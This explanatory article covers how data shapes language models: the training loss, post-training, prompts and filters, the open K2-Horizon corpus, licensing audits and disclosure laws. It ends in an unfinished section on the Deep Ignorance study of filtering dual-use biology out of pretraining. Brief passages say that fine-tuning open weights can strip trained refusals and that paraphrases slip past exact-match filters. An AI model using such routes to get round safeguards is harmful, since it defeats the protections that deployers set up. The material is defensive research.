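# How Data Shapes Generative AI: Pretraining, Post-Training, Prompts and Filters

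## How data enters a generative model at four stages

A generative model produces new text, images, sound or other material after training on many existing examples. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Data shapes a generative model's behaviour at four stages. Developers train the model on a very large corpus (pretraining) and then on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets (post-training). Users supply more text in their prompts. The company that runs the model may also check prompts and answers with filters, which rely on separate rules or examples. The legal scholar Paul Ohm (2024) set out this division for lawyers and policymakers in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* and add that every stage raises questions about who can get the data and who owns it.

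### Tokens, weights and the training loss

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "pump" is usually one token, while a part number may take several. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, used in arithmetic to turn a given text into probabilities. Before training, the weights are random. The developer then runs text through the model, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it.

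The size of the error is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given everything before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", take the negative natural logarithm, do the same for the other tokens and average the results.

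Suppose a repair manual reads "If the pump leaks, replace the seal", and the model gives the last three tokens probabilities of 0.25 ("replace"), 0.8 ("the") and 0.5 ("seal"). The negative logarithms are 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693, so the loss over these three tokens is 2.302 / 3, or about 0.77. A model certain of every correct token would score 0. A correct token given a probability of only 0.01 would add 4.6 to the sum, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Training works backwards from the loss to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower it, then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. If the three probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the loss drops to about 0.44.

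Weights adjusted on old text are meant to predict new text too. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) tests this using compression. With logarithms to base 2, the same sum is the number of bits needed to store a text with the model's help, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. Greene compressed a papal encyclical published about a year after the weights of the Qwen3 models came out. The compression program gzip needed 2.74 bits per byte, while the smallest Qwen3 model in the test needed 0.71 and the largest 0.56. The Qwen3 figures exclude the weights themselves, which take up 600 megabytes for the smallest model, so this is not a practical way to store a 239-kilobyte text. The encyclical was very unlikely to be in the training data, but the regularities in the weights still helped predict it.

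Developers still use the loss to guide their work. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the results of training a predictor on a very large corpus, and proposes the loss as a common measure across companies. The loss measures prediction, though, which, as Raschka points out, is different from success at a task.

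### One repair manual, four ways in

If a firm that makes water pumps has a 200-page repair manual, that text can reach a model by four routes, with quite different results.

If the manual is on the open web, a crawler may copy it, and the people who compile a pretraining corpus may keep it among billions of other documents. Training processes its tokens, perhaps only once, and each token slightly adjusts weights that every other document adjusts too. The model then predicts text about pumps slightly better and may be able to reproduce passages that the corpus repeated many times, but it doesn't store the manual as a file. These changes last as long as the weights do and are present in every copy of them. Ohm notes that someone who receives the weights gets the model's full capabilities without needing the training data or knowing what was in it. Only the developer can make these changes,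 with help from whoever assembled the dataset. The pump firm has little influence beyond publishing or withdrawing the manual, and withdrawing it after training doesn't change the weights.

In post-training, somebody first rewrites the manual as pairs of questions and desired answers. One question might be what a mechanic should check first when the outlet pressure has dropped. Supervised fine-tuning then continues training the model on those pairs. In *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann describe fine-tuning as essentially more training, often with the same algorithm, on different data and starting from weights that have already had some training. The firm could also collect preference data by showing an experienced mechanic two answers and recording which one the mechanic judges better.

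Either way the weights change, and the change is as durable as one made in pretraining, at least until somebody trains the model further. But this training takes far less data, and more people can do it. Ohm cites one experiment in which 80 handwritten question-answer pairs made a model less likely to produce unwanted text, and another that altered behaviour with as few as ten examples. LMSYS Org, a research group, made the chatbot model Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's publicly released Llama on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The pump firm could do the same with its manual if it has access to a model's weights or to a service that fine-tunes models for customers.

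A mechanic in a hurry would skip training and paste the relevant manual pages into the prompt. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but still changes the answer, because every next-token probability depends on the preceding text, which now includes those pages. With the right page before the question, the probability of the token "seal" might rise from 0.5 to 0.95. Researchers call this in-context learning, a slightly misleading name because the model is the same afterwards. The effect lasts only for that session and doesn't reach other users.

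Anyone who can type can do this, within the limits of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Software can also do it through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection when the question arrives and puts the pages it finds into the prompt. Lee and colleagues give the example of a legal search engine, where a new judgment can appear in answers once it is in the database, with no retraining. The pump firm could likewise correct a wrong torque value by replacing one file. A company that runs a chatbot can also attach standing instructions, called a "system prompt", to every conversation. Ohm concedes in a footnote that this begins to resemble something built into the product.

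The manual's last possible use is as a reference list for an output filter. Suppose a company running a chatbot has agreed not to reproduce the manual. It keeps a copy, compares each answer with it, and blocks any answer that repeats a long run of words. The model could still generate the passage, and would if someone ran it without the filter. Within the company's service, the filter applies to every user and session for as long as it is switched on. Only someone who controls what passes between the model and its users can install one. This kind of filter catches only exact matches to the text it lists. Ohm gives the example of a filter that blocks a politician's name but lets through a description of the office he ran for. A close paraphrase of the manual would get through in the same way. Many filters are therefore trained models themselves, with their own training data.

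### What each stage costs and who can use it

The table condenses Ohm's comparison of the stages on five points. It uses "post-training" where Ohm writes "fine-tuning", by which he means all training that follows the base model (the model that pretraining produces).

| Stage | Timing | Goal | Cost | Who can act | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | First | General capabilities | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | The wealthiest technology companies and countries | A trained model |
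| Post-training | After pretraining, repeatedly | Tailored, useful and aligned outputs | From a few dollars to millions | Anyone with a pretrained model, data and know-how | A trained model |
| In-context learning | After post-training, repeatedly | Better outputs | Negligible | Any user | A single set of outputs |
| Filtering | After pretraining or post-training | Fewer harmful inputs and outputs | Varies with the goal | Whoever deploys the model | No change to the model |

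The cost column is based on figures from early 2024, when Ohm was writing, and they are now out of date. An outside estimate then put the computing for GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, and OpenAI's chief executive had put GPT-4 above $100 million. OpenAI charged $0.008 per thousand tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5, so a single pass over 10,000 examples of 100 tokens each cost $8. The standard GPT-4 context window held 8,000 tokens, too few for our manual, while the later article by Lee and colleagues describes windows of hundreds of thousands. The gap between the prices has held up better than the prices themselves. A stage that costs millions of times more than another attracts different people and leaves less room for mistakes.

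Ohm concludes from this comparison that in many cases, though not all, post-training is the best stage for courts, regulators and legislators to act on. He argues that it offers the best balance of power, precision and disruption. Prompts affect one conversation at a time, and anyone who obtains the model can remove the filters. Pretraining affects everything the model does, so it is poorly suited to a narrow aim such as stopping a model from defaming one person. It is also very hard to do well. When Google built C4, a widely used web corpus, it dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities, which removed a disproportionate share of sites on LGBTQ topics. A developer who gets pretraining wrong can hardly afford to run it again, whereas a fine-tuned model can be fine-tuned again the next week. Post-training also suits the law's timing, because judges and regulators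 mostly get involved after a model exists.

He also lists the weaknesses of his candidate, fine-tuning. It has side effects nobody can predict well, people find ways around it, and it sometimes fails. He says adjusting the model's behaviour afterwards also does not fix the wrong if it lies in the copying for pretraining, as copyright owners allege in the United States and people invoking the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, allege in Europe.

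### A longer chain, and a blurred boundary

That exception shows what a scheme built around influence leaves out. Ohm asks where somebody can change a model's outputs, so his account starts with training. Lee and colleagues ask who handled a work on its way from author to output, because a copyright court will want to know, and they count eight stages:

1. the creation of expressive works
2. their conversion into data
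3. the collection and curation of datasets
4. pretraining
5. fine-tuning
6. release of the model or deployment in a service
7. generation
8. alignment, meaning further adjustment towards what users and developers want

Three of these stages come before any training. For the pump manual, they are the work of the technical writer, the person who made the PDF, and whoever put that PDF into a dataset, who may work for three unconnected organisations. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, was trained on datasets curated by LAION, a separate non-profit. After training, prompts belong to the generation stage and filters to the deployment stage. Alignment is a separate stage here, whereas Ohm treats it as a goal that developers mostly pursue during fine-tuning.

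The chain also has shortcuts and loops. Retrieval runs directly from dataset curation to generation, bypassing training. Outputs can return to the start as synthetic data for another model. Lee and colleagues observe that "base" and "fine-tuned" are relative terms, because a model is a base model when it enters a round of fine-tuning and a fine-tuned model when it comes out. The longer list is better for tracing responsibility, but four stages are enough to explain how data affects behaviour, as long as one keeps the people upstream in mind.

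Mid-training makes the stages harder to separate. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it to mean a phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data, often code, mathematics or instructions with answers, with general pretraining text. It is shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning. The question-answer pairs made from the manual, which looked like post-training data, could just as well be mixed with web pages in this phase, while the model is still learning to predict the next token. A downloaded "base model" may therefore have already been trained on questions and answers.

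The overlap has practical effects. Liu and colleagues pretrained small models on web text, with code making up 20 per cent of the mixture for part of the run, and then fine-tuned them on Python. The model with one billion weights finished with a loss of 1.89 on Python, compared with 2.17 when pretraining used only web text. How well fine-tuning works therefore depends partly on the data used just before it. Oddly, instruction-formatted data made almost no difference in these tests. The models were tiny by commercial standards, so the finding that code helped is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

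### Access and ownership

Whether a developer can obtain a text is a separate question from whether somebody may forbid or charge for its use. Access depends on practical matters, such as whether the text is online, behind a paywall, on a company server, or only on paper. Ownership, in the loose sense used in these debates, refers to legal claims, some of which are not property rights. If the pump manual is on the firm's public website, it is easy to copy even though it is fully under copyright. A manual from 1910 in a museum drawer may belong to nobody and still be useless for training until someone scans it.

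Several bodies of law can apply to the same pages. Copyright covers the manual's wording and drawings but not the facts in it. In the United States, whether training infringes copyright depends largely on whether it counts as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. EU copyright law instead has exceptions for text and data mining, and Cooper and colleagues explain that rights holders can opt out of the general exception through machine-readable notices or their terms of service. Under contract law, those terms also bind people who accepted them. Privacy law protects the customers and mechanics named in a service log, whoever holds the copyright. If the firm shows the manual only to its own technicians, trade secret law may protect the contents, including facts that copyright doesn't cover, as long as the firm takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Ohm also describes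 US lawsuits that challenge the scraping itself under statutes on unauthorised access to computers.

Working out which claims apply to a given dataset is often impossible in practice. Cooper and colleagues cite an audit in which about 65 per cent of the datasets in public AI repositories had missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information. Even a clear licence may cover less than it appears to, because compilers can license only what they own. The Pile, a large text corpus, was released under a permissive software licence, but Lee and colleagues point out that it contained Books3, a collection of books with content from a pirate source. Using only public-domain and permissively licensed text can also weaken a model. Lee and colleagues cite a language model trained this way that did worse on subjects such text covers thinly.

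Large companies can settle the ownership question for themselves by paying to license data. Exclusive deals limit everyone else's access, which is why Cooper and colleagues worry about a shrinking flow of open data. AI companies also often keep the details of their training data confidential, so the pump firm may hold a valid copyright but never find out that it had grounds to enforce it.

Which of the two questions matters more depends on the stage. In pretraining, a developer can usually collect data from the open web and argues about rights afterwards. Post-training data is often scarce because someone has to pay experts to write or judge it, but a firm that commissions the work can settle the rights in the same contract. At the prompt stage, the mechanic with the manual open on a screen already has access to it, but may have signed an agreement not to send it to an outside service. For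 the output filter, the chatbot company needs the manual's text, or at least a fingerprint computed from it, to keep the manual out of its answers.

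## K2-Horizon: a model with published training data

In November 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released K2-Horizon, a family of six language models. It also released the code behind them and 21.6 terabytes of training data, which most developers keep confidential. The accompanying report, *K2-Horizon* by the K2 Team (2026), is detailed enough for readers to follow a pretraining corpus from raw web pages to the finished mixture. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. The largest model, the flagship, uses only about 23 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs less computation than its size suggests.

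### From web crawl to corpus

The human-written part of the corpus starts from an older collection that Tang, Ranjan and colleagues describe in *TxT360* (2024). They combined 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 14 other sources. The web supplies 4.83 trillion tokens, far more than any other source. Research papers supply 155 billion, Wikipedia 36 billion and the legal collection FreeLaw 17 billion. The K2-Horizon team added two more web crawls, public collections of code and mathematics, and text in 17 languages.

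To clean raw web pages, programs identify each page's language, filter out pages by web address, clean the text line by line, discard poor documents and remove personal information. Many of the remaining pages are duplicates. A sample record in TxT360, a blog post about LG televisions, has 166 copies across 57 snapshots. The K2 team compares all its sources for duplicates and keeps the copy from the source that ranks higher on a fixed list, with Wikipedia near the top and the raw crawls at the bottom. If forty dealers had posted our pump manual, the corpus would ideally contain it once, which saves computing and makes a model less likely to memorize it.

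Next the team scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web text for quality. It ran three classifiers, small models that rate text, over 7.75 billion documents. One of them, FineWeb-Edu, rates educational value. The team converted each rating to a level from 0 to 19 and kept each document's highest level, so a page with levels 4, 9 and 18 was scored 18.

| Tier | Levels | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Documents (millions) |
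|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 980 | 14.5% | 947 |
| Medium-high | 18 | 915 | 13.6% | 771 |
| Medium | 12–17 | 3,278 | 48.5% | 3,323 |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 1,141 | 16.9% | 1,699 |
| Low | 0–6 | 440 | 6.5% | 1,011 |

Because each page keeps its highest rating, any one classifier can promote it, even if the others rate it low. This gives some protection against the kind of mistake Google made with its word list for C4, but it also lets through text that one classifier wrongly rates highly. The team still found it necessary to read documents. It wrote a small tool that displays random ones, and reports that this uncovered many faults in its pipelines.

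The last cleaning step removes benchmark questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model that has trained on them may score well from memory. The team's program looks for any run of eight tokens that a training document shares with a benchmark item, extends the match as far as it goes, and gives rare phrases more weight. If the match scores above a set threshold, the team removes the whole document. The team checked its data against 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. By its main count, it removed 88,625 documents, and about 85 per cent of the matches came from two versions of one general-knowledge test, MMLU. The search misses paraphrased or translated questions. The models that wrote the synthetic data may also have been trained on the benchmarks, and searching this corpus cannot rule that out.

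### Ten trillion tokens written by other models

About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic. Two models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, generated most of them. For mathematics, the team began with about 250 million problems. Qwen3 generated 800 billion tokens of worked solutions, and GPT-OSS generated another 424 billion. GPT-OSS then rewrote the Qwen3 solutions as study guides (566 billion tokens) and as dialogues such as debates and interviews (1.5 trillion). For programming, GPT-OSS generated 259 million tasks and solved many of them.

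The largest set, at 3.18 trillion tokens, was built using retrieval. The team built a search index over 994 million documents and collected about 6 million questions. For each question, it retrieved the eight best documents and prompted GPT-OSS to write a text based on them, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or a project plan with a fixed budget. The team wanted to supply text that shows planning or weighing of alternatives, which it considers rare on the web.

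In the mixture that the team favoured, the four mostly synthetic categories make up 44.8 per cent of the corpus, just under 10 trillion of 22 trillion tokens. That figure probably understates how much of the text came from models, because the web category contains synthetic text too. The team took much of its web data from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC datasets, and about three quarters of the tokens it kept from them are rephrasings, translations or generated question-answer pairs.

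A model that receives the same request many times writes much the same thing each time, so the team varied its requests with what it calls "diversity knobs", attributes of a prompt that a program sets at random. For a programming task, for example, the knobs set the difficulty, how vaguely the user describes the task, the field of application (one of 90), and twelve yes-or-no features, such as whether to include starter code. The yes-or-no features alone give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and all the knobs together give 50.3 million. Each request also names one of 1,304 algorithms or data structures, which brings the total to about 66 billion, not counting the snippet of real code that the team adds for inspiration.

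The team measured how repetitive the data was by compressing it, since repetitive text shrinks more. Greene used the same link between repetition and predictability. An early version of the retrieval-based data, without search or knobs, compressed much more than natural text, while the final version came close to it. Some habits remained, such as GPT-OSS ending 73 per cent of its programming tasks with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team had to remove the phrase.

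### Wrong answers as mislabelled tokens

Most of this synthetic text is unverified. The team didn't compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs. It did check some smaller sets, such as answers that had to meet a word limit or contain a keyword. It also removed documents with faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops or text that broke off.

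The K2 Team defends this choice by arguing that discarding every solution with a wrong answer would lose thousands of useful tokens to remove a few bad ones, and would make the corpus less varied. In pretraining, every token serves as a label for the text before it. A document that contains "2 + 2 = 5" has one wrong label, but the tokens around it are still good examples of notation and method.

The loss formula supports this up to a point. Training averages the loss over all tokens, so one wrong figure in an 8,000-token solution is a tiny part of the signal. For any context, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows in the data. Suppose 100 solutions reach the same step, where 80 have the correct number and the other 20 each have a different wrong one. The ideal prediction gives the correct number a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.01. A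 model with these probabilities that always outputs the most probable token would get this step right every time, even though 20 per cent of its training examples got it wrong.

If the teacher makes a systematic error on this kind of problem and writes the same wrong number in 60 of the 100 solutions, the student's best prediction is that wrong number. The argument therefore depends on errors being scattered, and the corpus's heavy reliance on one teacher gives some reason to doubt that they are. It also assumes that errors stay isolated, but a wrong sign in the third line of a derivation affects every later line. Those lines may follow correctly from the ones before them, which makes them valid labels by the team's definition, but they are also examples of continuing from a false step as if it were correct.

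For mid-training, the team collected 2.3 million records of a model working on code, and in every one the code was in a folder called /workspace. No token in those records was wrong, but the trained model kept looking for that folder when the code was elsewhere. On tasks that didn't state the location, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40 per cent. In another case, early data contained calls to software tools that the prompt had never listed, and the resulting model often invented tool calls. Neither case involves a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, so neither directly refutes the argument. But both suggest that the proportion of wrong tokens is a poor guide to the harm, because a model learns even a small flaw if it recurs throughout the data.

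The team was more cautious in practice than the argument suggests. When it made coding tasks whose solutions it wouldn't check, it gave more hints for large changes, since tasks that are too hard tend to produce wrong solutions. In the last phase of fine-tuning, it trained only on solutions it had found to be correct. The models' strong mathematics scores fit the claim that unverified text is useful, but they don't isolate its effect from that of the rest of the corpus. Comparing models trained on checked and unchecked versions of the same solutions would be a much better test. The argument seems sound for easy problems, where the teacher is mostly right. It is weakest for hard problems, where the teacher's most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

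### Choosing a mixture by prediction

Once the data was ready, the team compared three mixtures to decide how much of each kind to use. The web-heavy mixture had 36.8 per cent web text and 4.1 per cent SFT-style data (instructions with answers, and similar text). The SFT-heavy mixture had 23.0 per cent web text and 13.1 per cent SFT-style data, and the third was heavy in mathematics. Training a full-size model on each mixture would have cost too much, so the team used small models to predict the results.

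It did this in two steps. First, for each mixture, it trained 33 models with between 36 million and 1.5 billion weights, on up to 59 billion tokens, and measured their loss on several kinds of held-out text. It then fitted scaling laws, formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. One of the forms it used can be written

loss ≈ a − b × log P − c × log N

where P is the number of weights, N is the number of training tokens, and a, b and c come from the small runs. A mixture with a worse starting point but larger values of b or c eventually overtakes one that starts well. The second step converts losses into benchmark scores, using a statistical model that the team fitted to earlier experiments.

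| Average score on 13 benchmarks | Web-heavy | SFT-heavy | Web-heavy lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, measured | 36.6 | 40.5 | −3.9 |
| 3.6 billion, predicted | 51.8 | 49.6 | +2.2 |
| 7.0 billion, predicted | 53.6 | 51.3 | +2.3 |
| 31.2 billion, predicted | 57.4 | 55.1 | +2.3 |

The SFT-heavy mixture was the best of the three in the measured runs, but it was predicted to be the worst at about 32 billion weights, with the maths-heavy mixture in between at 56.7. The team's explanation is that SFT-style and mathematical text helps a model quickly but gives smaller and smaller gains, while broad web text keeps helping as the model's capacity grows. The team followed the prediction and used a version of the web-heavy mixture.

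The predicted lead hardly changes between 3.6 and 31.2 billion weights, though. If model size were the main cause of the reversal, the lead should keep growing. The predictions also assume 20 trillion training tokens, about 340 times more than the largest run behind the scaling laws, so the amount of text may matter more than the size of the model. Extrapolating that far also makes a predicted gap of about two points uncertain, and nobody has trained the SFT-heavy version at full size to check it. The team considers the mixture a minor factor and credits its largest gains to new and varied data.

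### Mid-training and the flagship's proportions

After pretraining, the team trained the flagship on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully chosen text. This mid-training had four stages and extended the context window from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. The data included long documents, reasoning, conversations, and records of models using tools. Much of the coding material began as pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project. For 14.6 million documents, the team kept the human code and had a larger Qwen model write the thoughts a developer might have had before each change.

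The scores below are percentages. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. AIME 2026 tests competition mathematics, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. MBPP tests the ability to write short Python programs, and IFEval tests whether an answer follows instructions about its form.

| After stage | Tokens (trillions) | Context window | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | GSM8K | MBPP | IFEval, by prompt |
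|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 32k | 89.1 | 70.7 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 85.8 | 85.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 128k | 89.1 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 88.7 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 512k | 89.3 | 78.1 | 91.9 | 95.3 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 512k | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 90.6 |

General knowledge scores barely changed after the first stage, while science scores rose by 14 points and competition mathematics scores by 11. This roughly matches the controlled experiments of Liu and colleagues, who found that mid-training helps most in fields far from ordinary web text, such as code and mathematics. They also found that it reduces forgetting. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, a model mid-trained on mathematics had a loss of 3.02 on ordinary web text, compared with 3.13 for a model that wasn't. Switching entirely to specialised text worked less well than mixing it with general text.

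Small changes in the table mean little. The Python score dropped by more than four points in stage 3 and then recovered. In the 3.7-billion-weight model, one knowledge score fell by about 28 points at a single checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no matching jump in the loss. The table also doesn't show what stage 1 added, because the team tested the pretraining checkpoints differently.

Fine-tuning then used another 330 billion tokens, which gives the following proportions for the flagship:

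| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 | 87.1% |
| Mid-training | 1.9 | 11.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.33 | 1.9% |
| Total | 17.33 | 100% |

The count leaves out reinforcement learning, a stage between mid-training and fine-tuning in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Only about one token in 53 belongs to fine-tuning, but 330 billion tokens is still far more than the handful of examples used in some of the experiments that Ohm cites. Fine-tuning on a few examples can redirect a finished model, but building a competitive assistant takes much more data. The team also says it doesn't strictly separate mid-training data from post-training data, so the division between stages is partly a matter of labeling.

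Developers divide their training tokens between pretraining and mid-training in different proportions. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists 1 trillion tokens of mid-training after 8 trillion of pretraining for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, close to K2-Horizon's ratio. DeepSeek-V3 followed 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining with only 120 billion of mid-training, all to extend the context window.

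### What an open licence can grant

The institute released its models and most of its datasets under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and its web collection under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that mainly requires attribution. These releases cover a large part of the training data, though at the launch MBZUAI quoted one of the institute's directors as saying that each model ships with its training data. The team does not redistribute its multilingual text or the public datasets it took from others, including NVIDIA's. For mid-training and post-training, it mostly provides programs that can regenerate the data.

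So anyone who wants to rebuild the corpus has to accept other people's terms. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, which covers one of the collections the team used, requires users to agree to use the data only to train models. NVIDIA bases this on fair use, not on permission from the people who wrote the text. It also warns that models trained on the data may have to follow the licences of Qwen and DeepSeek, whose models generated some of it.

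Like any compiler, the institute can license only its selection of documents, its annotations and whatever rights exist in its synthetic text. If the web collection contains the pump manual, the CC BY license doesn't give a downloader the pump firm's permission to use it, or waive the privacy rights of a customer named on page 12. Some of the synthetic text came from GPT-OSS and Qwen3, whose training corpora OpenAI and Alibaba have not published, so part of this open corpus derives from closed ones. It is also disputed whether the owner of a model that generates such text can restrict training on it.

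Labels can also omit conditions that apply to some of the data. The page for LLM360's *TxT360* lists the licence for the whole collection as ODC-BY, which requires attribution. The collection includes Wikipedia, whose licence also requires anyone who shares adapted text to do so under the same terms. The label is accurate, because ODC-BY covers the collection as a database and doesn't change the rights in each document, but a developer who reads only the label will miss Wikipedia's stricter condition.

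Licence information is often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent and got it wrong in over half of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains in which a dataset feeds a model and the model feeds an application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Where every link had one, permissive licences reached the application 95 per cent of the time, while each category of stricter licence did so less than 7 per cent of the time. One Wikipedia dataset began 4,849 chains, and its licence conditions survived in 86 of them.

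Their best-known example of a false label is Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books inside The Pile. It circulated under the permissive MIT licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

Even an accurate permissive label may not be enough, because permissive licences generally require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5 per cent of permissively labelled datasets lacked the full licence text and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and a notice. By comparison, 74.2 per cent of software applications on GitHub had both, so the problem has more to do with AI developers' habits than with the licences.

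Both 2026 audits cover only models that declare their training data. According to the first audit, these make up 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The audits also measure paperwork, which can't establish whether an author objects when a notice is missing, or whether the person who attached a perfect notice had the right to do so.

### Training only on openly licensed text

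One way to avoid most of these problems is to train only on public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of such text and two models trained on it, both called Comma and each with 7 billion weights. The paper reports that the models are comparable to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

The difficulty with open text is how little of it there is. One Comma model was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, but *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025), which used Comma for code editing, notes that the larger set mostly repeats the smaller. The K2-Horizon model of about the same size was trained on 22 trillion. A developer may lose little by using open text when competitors train on the same amount, except on subjects that open text covers thinly, but falls behind when they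 can use twenty times more.

Synthetic data could fill some of the gap, and K2-Horizon shows that a team can produce trillions of tokens of it. But if the teacher model was trained on unlicensed books and articles, the student's corpus is openly licensed only in a narrow sense. A stricter approach would need a teacher trained on openly licensed text, and Comma, which was trained that way, is much weaker than GPT-OSS. Open licensing also depends on correct license labels, so the errors that the audits found are a risk here too.

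### What developers must disclose

Publishing a whole corpus is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining providers on 2 August 2026. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but still need this summary. The Commission's template asks providers to name large public datasets and, for text they scraped themselves, to list the top 10 per cent of web domains by volume, though small companies may list fewer.

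California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data. Just before the law took effect, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. A stricter California bill, AB 412, would have made developers document the copyrighted works they used and given rights holders a way to ask about them, but it did not pass, according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026).

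They also argue that Europe's system relies on trust. Providers describe how they filtered their data, and regulators look further only after somebody reports an infringement. This is hard for small rights holders, who must know about the copying before they can report it. The pump firm's website would almost certainly fall outside the top 10 per cent of domains, and a Californian summary could describe it with a phrase such as "publicly available web pages". TxT360 keeps the web address of each page taken from Common Crawl, so the firm can search the dataset for its own.

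## Deep Ignorance: removing a subject from the pretraining data

The K2-Horizon team removed duplicates, poor text and benchmark questions from its corpus. A developer can also remove a whole subject so that the model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't check users' prompts or the model's answers, and anyone can download the model and fine-tune it to remove its trained refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists such tampering better if the unwanted material was never in its pretraining data. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford.

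### A blocklist and a classifier

The subject removed in Deep Ignorance was dual-use biology, meaning research with legitimate purposes that could also help somebody build a biological weapon. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training text.

To build the filter, the team started with scientific papers that experts had collected for a safety benchmark. A Llama model extracted technical terms from the papers, and 6,178 terms remained after a second check. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the corpus. The team could either remove all the others or pass them to a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, that estimated how likely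 a text was to concern the unwanted subject.

The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96 per cent. The team replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science similar. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

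The blocklist was crude, with terms such as "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly" that appear in plenty of ordinary medical writing. In a test it caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and the proportion was probably higher in real web text. The team also ran a version that removed a flagged document only if the classifier put the probability that it was relevant above 50 per cent. This version removed just 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents, or about one in nine of those flagged. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

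### What the filtered models lost

To measure the models' knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The team therefore built two harder versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each option to the model separately. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrects for length, and picks the most probable. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version.

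| Score (%) | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
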